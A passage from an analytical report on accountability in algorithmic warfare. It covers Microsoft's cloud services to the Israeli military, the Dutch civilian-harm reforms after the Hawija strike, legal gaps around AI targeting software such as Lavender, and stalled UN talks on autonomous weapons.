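The sales label is good evidence that companies can profit from using a war as a test, but it does not show that testing causes more civilian deaths. A product used in combat may also be more reliable, and Ukraine has its own urgent reasons to try new weapons. To link the testing to civilian harm, researchers would need to know which prototypes the companies tried, where, and what happened to the people nearby.

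According to IRW, Hoijtink has also stressed the role of Google, Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir in the kill chain. Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* that reliance on defence firms is eroding national sovereignty, security and accountability. In a 2026 letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government calls AI decision-support systems an operational necessity and says that Palantir dominates the market. A ministry with few suppliers for a product it needs is in a weak position to demand explanations from the seller.

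Suppliers can refuse to take part, but that may not stop a project. After its workers protested, Google decided not to renew its Maven contract. Cukor turned to Palantir, which developed the pilot for Maven Smart System. By 2025, Manson said, Google had dropped its objections to weapons work.

### What Microsoft could see and what it could stop

Microsoft's work for the Israeli military is a good test of Gould's claim that companies deny control. In a statement of 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with software, its Azure cloud service and AI services, including translation. It said an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. But it said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds,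 and the reviews covered neither.

Microsoft denied that it could see how its technology was used, but it did not deny that it had control. It presented its terms of service as a form of control, since they banned any use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Taken literally, this would rule out using Azure in any attack, which is a strange condition to put on a defence ministry at war. Microsoft had also given the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages after 7 October 2023, approving some requests and refusing others, so it clearly had a say in how its technology was used in those weeks.

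Microsoft said it had not built the surveillance or operational software that worried its employees. But Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate surveillance material, which it could cross-check with its own targeting systems. If a translated phone call helps the military put a man on a target list, the translation service has contributed to choosing him, even if nobody at Microsoft sees the list.

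On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 of the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith (2025) announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services.

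Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy promises to customers. But the investigators found their evidence in Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and other business records, without opening the ministry's files. The company could therefore have learned more than it knew in May without breaking those promises.

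Microsoft has a reasonable defence. A cloud company can tell from a storage bill how much data a customer keeps, but not that the data are phone calls, and reading customers' files to check on them would itself be surveillance. The first review had been a general search for harm, while the Guardian gave investigators a specific unit and kind of data to look for.

This defence explains why Microsoft did not know how its services were being used, but it does not show that Microsoft lacked control. The company cut off the services seven weeks after the article appeared, which it could have done at any time. Outsiders provided the information and the pressure that led it to act. The case refutes the claim that suppliers have no control, but it also shows that a supplier's control may do little until someone else exposes how its services are being used.

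Microsoft's position resembles strategic ignorance, because not looking protects the company as well as its customer. But a privacy rule that covers customers generally is weak evidence that Microsoft wanted not to know about this one. Local managers may also have known things that headquarters did not. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after an internal investigation. The investigation had examined a claim that local managers were not fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft declined to comment on the report.

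Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026. *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the findings unchanged. In it, the company promised stricter checks before national security contracts, a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries, and better ways for staff to raise concerns. The clearance review may matter most, since secrecy rules could prevent a local employee from telling headquarters what a customer is doing. The Decoder pointed out that the summary did not mention the departures in Israel. Microsoft also did not repeat its May 2025 statement that it had found no evidence of harm in Gaza, but its confirmed findings concern storage and AI services and do not connect the recordings to any particular airstrike. Whether a supplier could be criminally liable if such a connection were shown is a separate legal question.

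The withdrawal was also limited, as Microsoft still supplies the ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. According to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), rights groups called on the company to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses. In a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, intelligence sources said Unit 8200 planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. Globes later reported estimates that Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. Amazon and Google are believed to have signed contracts that make it harder for them to cancel on their own. If so, they have less control than Microsoft had because they agreed to give it up.

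## What Gould proposes, and what Dutch reforms have achieved

Microsoft cut off part of its service only after a newspaper found out what its customer was storing. The reforms Gould has worked for would make an army disclose more about its own attacks without waiting for a newspaper to investigate. She developed them with other researchers and campaigners in response to Hawija, so they deal with airstrikes in general and not with software. She has made no equally specific proposal on legal responsibility, where the main ideas come from other scholars, including Jessica Dorsey, who runs the programme on algorithmic warfare with her.

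### The road map

On 29 May 2020 six organisations proposed a "road map" for changing how the Dutch defence ministry handles civilian harm. They were Airwars, Amnesty Netherlands, the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), the Open State Foundation, the peace organisation PAX and Gould's IRW programme, according to CIVIC's *After Hawija*. The ministry agreed to talks, which continued until 2024. Utrecht University's *After 'Hawija'* says Gould and Demmers led the Utrecht team, but the six organisations made the proposals jointly.

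The group presented ten recommendations in July 2021. Defence minister Kajsa Ollongren responded on 7 April 2022 with a ten-step plan, set out in the Defence Ministry's *Nederlandse deelname aan vredesmissies* (2022). Five steps took effect at once. They concern missions under Article 100 of the constitution, which requires the government to inform parliament before it sends troops abroad to uphold the international legal order. The government's letters to parliament now include a section on the risk to civilians. Where relevant, this section describes the position of the Dutch red card holder, how much intelligence the Netherlands receives about targets, and how the coalition investigates and compensates harm. The government also announces how much it will disclose about its strikes. It reviews that decision at least once a year and may then disclose more or less.

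Before the Hawija strike, such a letter would have let MPs ask what would happen if an ally withheld intelligence. But the plan does not oblige the ministry to obtain the missing information. Ollongren also ruled out telling parliament in advance how many civilian deaths the government would accept, because she considered this a military judgement.

In May 2024 the group credited the plan with some results. The ministry had created a task force on protecting civilians, informed parliament about the risks of two new missions, and used its new investigation procedures after press reports about a 2016 strike on Mosul. The group's second set of recommendations, which Airwars (2024) published, asked for much more:

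- monthly figures on Dutch strikes by place, aircraft and type of munition
- a unit that travels with the troops to track and investigate civilian harm
- minimum standards that a coalition must meet before the Netherlands joins it
- a national fund for voluntary payments to victims
- information for parliament about the risks of military support to allies that Article 100 does not cover

It also asked for a place where civilians could report harm, which Ollongren had promised in December 2023. The online reporting centre opened on 30 December 2024 and was the first in Europe, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Portal to report suspected civilian harm open* (2024).

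The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Reporting civilian harm* explains how people can report deaths, injuries and serious damage to private property from Article 100 missions since 2000. A case manager aims to respond within seven working days. Staff then check, as far as they can, whether the Dutch military used force at the reported time and place, and decide whether to start a full investigation. People cannot report anonymously, though an organisation can file on a victim's behalf. Nobody can use the form to claim compensation.

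The form also includes a question about why the person believes Dutch forces were involved. Nobody in Hawija could have answered that before the Dutch role became public in 2019. The centre will therefore work much better if the ministry publishes where and when it strikes. Ollongren acknowledged in her plan that such details help outsiders trace suspected deaths to the Netherlands.

In Utrecht University's *Dutch Ministry of Defence has opened civilian harm reporting center*, Gould called the centre "a direct result of our engagement" with the ministry. The timing supports her claim, since the ministry made its promise during the talks. But by the group's own account, the minister ordered the original policy review only after five parliamentary debates and three votes of no confidence. The group also wanted the ministry to publish how many reports lead to an investigation, which would be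 a better measure of the centre's success than whether a reporting form exists.

None of these measures mentions AI. They apply to all attacks, including those on targets that software recommended, but they do not require the ministry to disclose the software's role. The Article 100 letter would be an obvious place to disclose it, because the letter can already describe the Dutch position in the targeting process. The omission is odd for a government that launched a Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in 2023. Gould has not proposed a specific disclosure rule for AI targeting either.

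### What survivors said

Gould's team has done more to investigate harm than to propose how others should investigate it. *After the Strike* (2022), by PAX, IRW and the Al-Ghad League for Woman and Child Care, relies mainly on interviews with 119 victims of the Hawija strike, as DutchNews.nl reported, and also uses visual material. The researchers, who did their fieldwork in 2021, counted at least 85 deaths and dozens of injuries, some permanent. PAX also lists lost homes and businesses, displacement, poorer access to basic needs and severe economic harm.

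In a later article in the geography journal *Antipode*, *Investigating Remote Warfare as the Radical Undoing of Life*, Gould, Demmers and colleagues (2026) use this research to argue that harm compounds over time. For example, a family that loses its workshop may then be unable to pay to treat an injury. They add that remote warfare undoes "the human ability to seek redress and speak back".

The death toll is the most certain of these findings, because relatives can name the dead. The lasting damage is harder to attribute to the strike, because the interviews took place six years later, IS ruled the town for two of those years, and other coalition bombs fell on it too. Survivors can show that a family lost its income when the warehouses exploded, but to estimate how much of the town's later poverty came from that night, researchers would have to compare it with a similar town that had no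 such explosion.

This matters under the law of war, where an attack's legality depends on the harm its planners could have expected. In the podcast episode *Hawija*, which also featured Gould, the international lawyer Machiko Kanetake discussed what evidence of long-term effects would be needed to assess that harm.

### The official inquiry and the money

The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija published its report on 27 January 2025. That day the news agency ANP reported that Gould found the voices of civilian victims missing from it, according to Utrecht University's *Dr. Lauren Gould*. A full account of the strike needs survivors' testimony, because they know things that a ministry's files do not contain, such as who lived above which workshop. It also needs the commission's findings, because the commission could question officials and read secret documents, and the field researchers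 could not.

In March 2025 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported on the destruction of a video from the morning after the strike. The commission had missed this and had to write an addendum. In the debate on the addendum, the MP Kati Piri told the Tweede Kamer that the images had been missing for ten years and proved that the scale of the damage had been clear immediately. If she is right, the images weaken the ministry's claims of ignorance about 2015.

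The cabinet responded to the inquiry by again apologising to parliament for informing it wrongly and late. The victims did not receive an apology until early 2026, when the then defence minister apologised in person in Hawija.

Money has caused a longer dispute. In 2022 the Dutch Ministry of Defence reported spending about 4.4 million euros on reconstruction projects in the town, and by 2026 MPs were asking how it would spend 10 million euros for the community. The ministry has refused to pay individual victims. The Dutch government holds that it is responsible for the consequences of a lawful attack but not liable for them, and that voluntary payments would make victims of future lawful attacks expect the same. Dilan Yeşilgöz, defence minister since 2026, added in June that such payments would be hard to carry out and might be arbitrary, according to Dagelijkse Standaard's *Defensie blijft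 tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026).

The Tweede Kamer nevertheless adopted a motion by Piri asking the government to examine limited payments in well-documented cases. Yeşilgöz declined on 13 July. In a memo that day, the Dutch Ministry of Defence argued that paying only people with good documentation would create an inequality the cabinet could not explain.

The fear of a precedent is a serious reason not to compensate individuals, but the practical objections are weaker, because the Dutch Ministry of Defence has not examined individual victims' files. It told parliament that it had not done so because the cabinet had chosen to compensate the community. MPs in the Tweede Kamer asked how the ministry could then say that the information from PAX, the Iraqi organisation Ashor and Utrecht University fell short of the "legal bar".

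Gould's idea of strategic ignorance fits this dispute better than it fitted Bijleveld's answers in 2020, because the ministry has said that it did not try to find out. But the ministry gives a policy reason for this, which MPs have challenged.

The ministry treats mistakes differently. In March 2026 it apologised for a strike on the wrong target in Mosul that killed university staff, and offered compensation for the damage, according to *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul*, by Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represents the families. In Hawija the Dutch had attacked the right target, with disastrous effects.

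This distinction would matter a great deal in algorithmic warfare. In the earlier example of 100 bombed houses, 110 civilians died because the software had marked the wrong men and 900 because the army bombed real fighters at home. If a government followed the Dutch approach and considered the attacks on real fighters lawful, only the relatives of the 110 could expect an offer of compensation, and they would have to show that the army had targeted the wrong man.

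### Records only the army has

Field research could tell those relatives part of what happened. In the case of the two brothers, an interviewer could learn that the dead man had been given a fighter's old phone, but not whether he was on the list because of it or whether an officer had seen any other evidence against him.

For that, an investigator would need the man's score and the data behind it, the cut-off on that day and the name of the person who set it. They would also need the version of the software, since an update can change the scores. The times of the software's recommendation and the officer's approval would show how long any check could have lasted. The investigator would also need the recommendations that officers rejected. Their approval would have made a difference if they had turned down one target in five, but it would be hard to believe that they were checking if they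 had approved 10,000 in a row.

The road map group proposed a central database of civilian harm with a reference code for each incident. The ministry could store records of this kind there, although the group did not ask for them.

The Hague District Court (2022) ruled on the bombing of a *quala*, a walled farmstead, in Chora, Afghanistan. The logbooks for the hours before the attack did not show why the farmstead was a military target. The court therefore presumed that the bombing had broken the rule that armies must distinguish between civilian and military targets. By this reasoning, a state that could not explain why its software had picked a house might also lose in court. But this was a ruling by a court of first instance, and it held that the European human rights duty to investigate deaths did not apply to the case.

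The survivors of Hawija have also sued. According to PAX, the court suggested in an interim ruling that the state release its documents. The case was still pending in July 2026, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence has acknowledged that the judgment could lead to damages for individuals.

### Whether the law has a gap

The law may not need to change if better records would settle who was responsible. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use, and must repair the harm from its violations. A person who commits a war crime is criminally liable. Under command responsibility, a commander is also liable for crimes by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known about them and did not try to prevent or punish them.

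These rules cover much of what the Israeli officers described. If Israel attacked people without taking feasible precautions to verify who they were, it broke the law, and using Lavender is no defence. A commander who knowingly orders an attack that will kill a clearly excessive number of civilians can be guilty of a war crime without any new rule about AI. Access to the files and a court able to enforce its judgment are missing in these cases.

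The mistake about the brother is different because war crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and an officer who honestly believed the man was a fighter did not intend to kill a civilian. Command responsibility may not apply either, because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and software cannot commit one. The data scientists, the superior who lowered the cut-off and the officer who checked only a voice may each have been careless without committing a crime. So the state may be responsible even though no individual is guilty. This is a real gap in criminal law, although it could also arise before AI when human analysts were careless.

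If the Hawija strike was lawful, as the government maintains, nobody would be liable even if the records were complete. The disagreement would then be about how much harm the law should allow. Gould and her co-authors say in the *Antipode* article that they only briefly open the debate on responsibility, and they leave the legal remedies to others.

### Suppliers and decision-support systems

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, wants enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that develop them, according to the Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026). He is concerned with weapons that operate without human control, but the same reasoning could apply to targeting software. A company that might have to pay damages would have a reason to find out how its customers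 use its products.

Criminal law is a harder route. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices* (2026) considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. The court can try people but not companies, and the statute's rule on assistance requires the helper to have acted for the purpose of making the crime easier. A manager who sold cloud storage for profit without asking how it would be used would probably not meet that test.

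*Human Responsibility and Accountability* (2026), published by the Hague research institute HCSS, notes that the UN's latest expert report on autonomous weapons places few direct obligations on companies. The paper proposes technical standards and a new legal review whenever someone modifies a system. Repeated reviews would suit decision-support systems because an army can change how Lavender, for example, works by moving a cut-off, without buying a new product.

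Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that people underestimate decision-support systems because they assume a human will correct the errors. Her main concern is the test of excessive harm, which requires a commander to weigh the circumstances of each attack. Software encourages commanders to replace that judgement with a number, such as a maximum for expected civilian deaths. An officer may then treat any attack below the maximum as acceptable, even if the army could have avoided the deaths by waiting an hour.

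She recommends that systems undergo legal review throughout their life, and that a person be required to stop and decide at set points in the targeting process, with more time for riskier attacks. These pauses could become a formality too if the officer has no evidence to examine. She also proposes comparing the civilian harm that planners predicted with the harm that occurred, which would be harder to evade. At Hawija, planners predicted none, and field research found at least 85 deaths. An army that made this comparison routinely would discover that its assumptions were wrong, whether they came from an analyst or from software. It would also need to send people to count the dead, as Gould's team did.

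### What the UN talks leave out

States could write such limits into a treaty, but the main negotiations are about autonomous weapons, which are a different technology. In November 2026 the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a majority first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and both phrases were gone by half past three.

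The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks among the 128 countries will continue until 2028.

A stronger result would not have covered the systems that Gould studies in Gaza. Dorsey points out that these UN discussions have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons since they began in 2013. A draft definition from November 2024 covers systems that can select and attack a target "without intervention by a human user". Lavender falls outside that definition because an officer approves each attack. A ban on autonomous weapons could even make nominal approval more attractive, because an army could probably avoid the ban by having an officer spend 20 seconds approving each target, as B. did.
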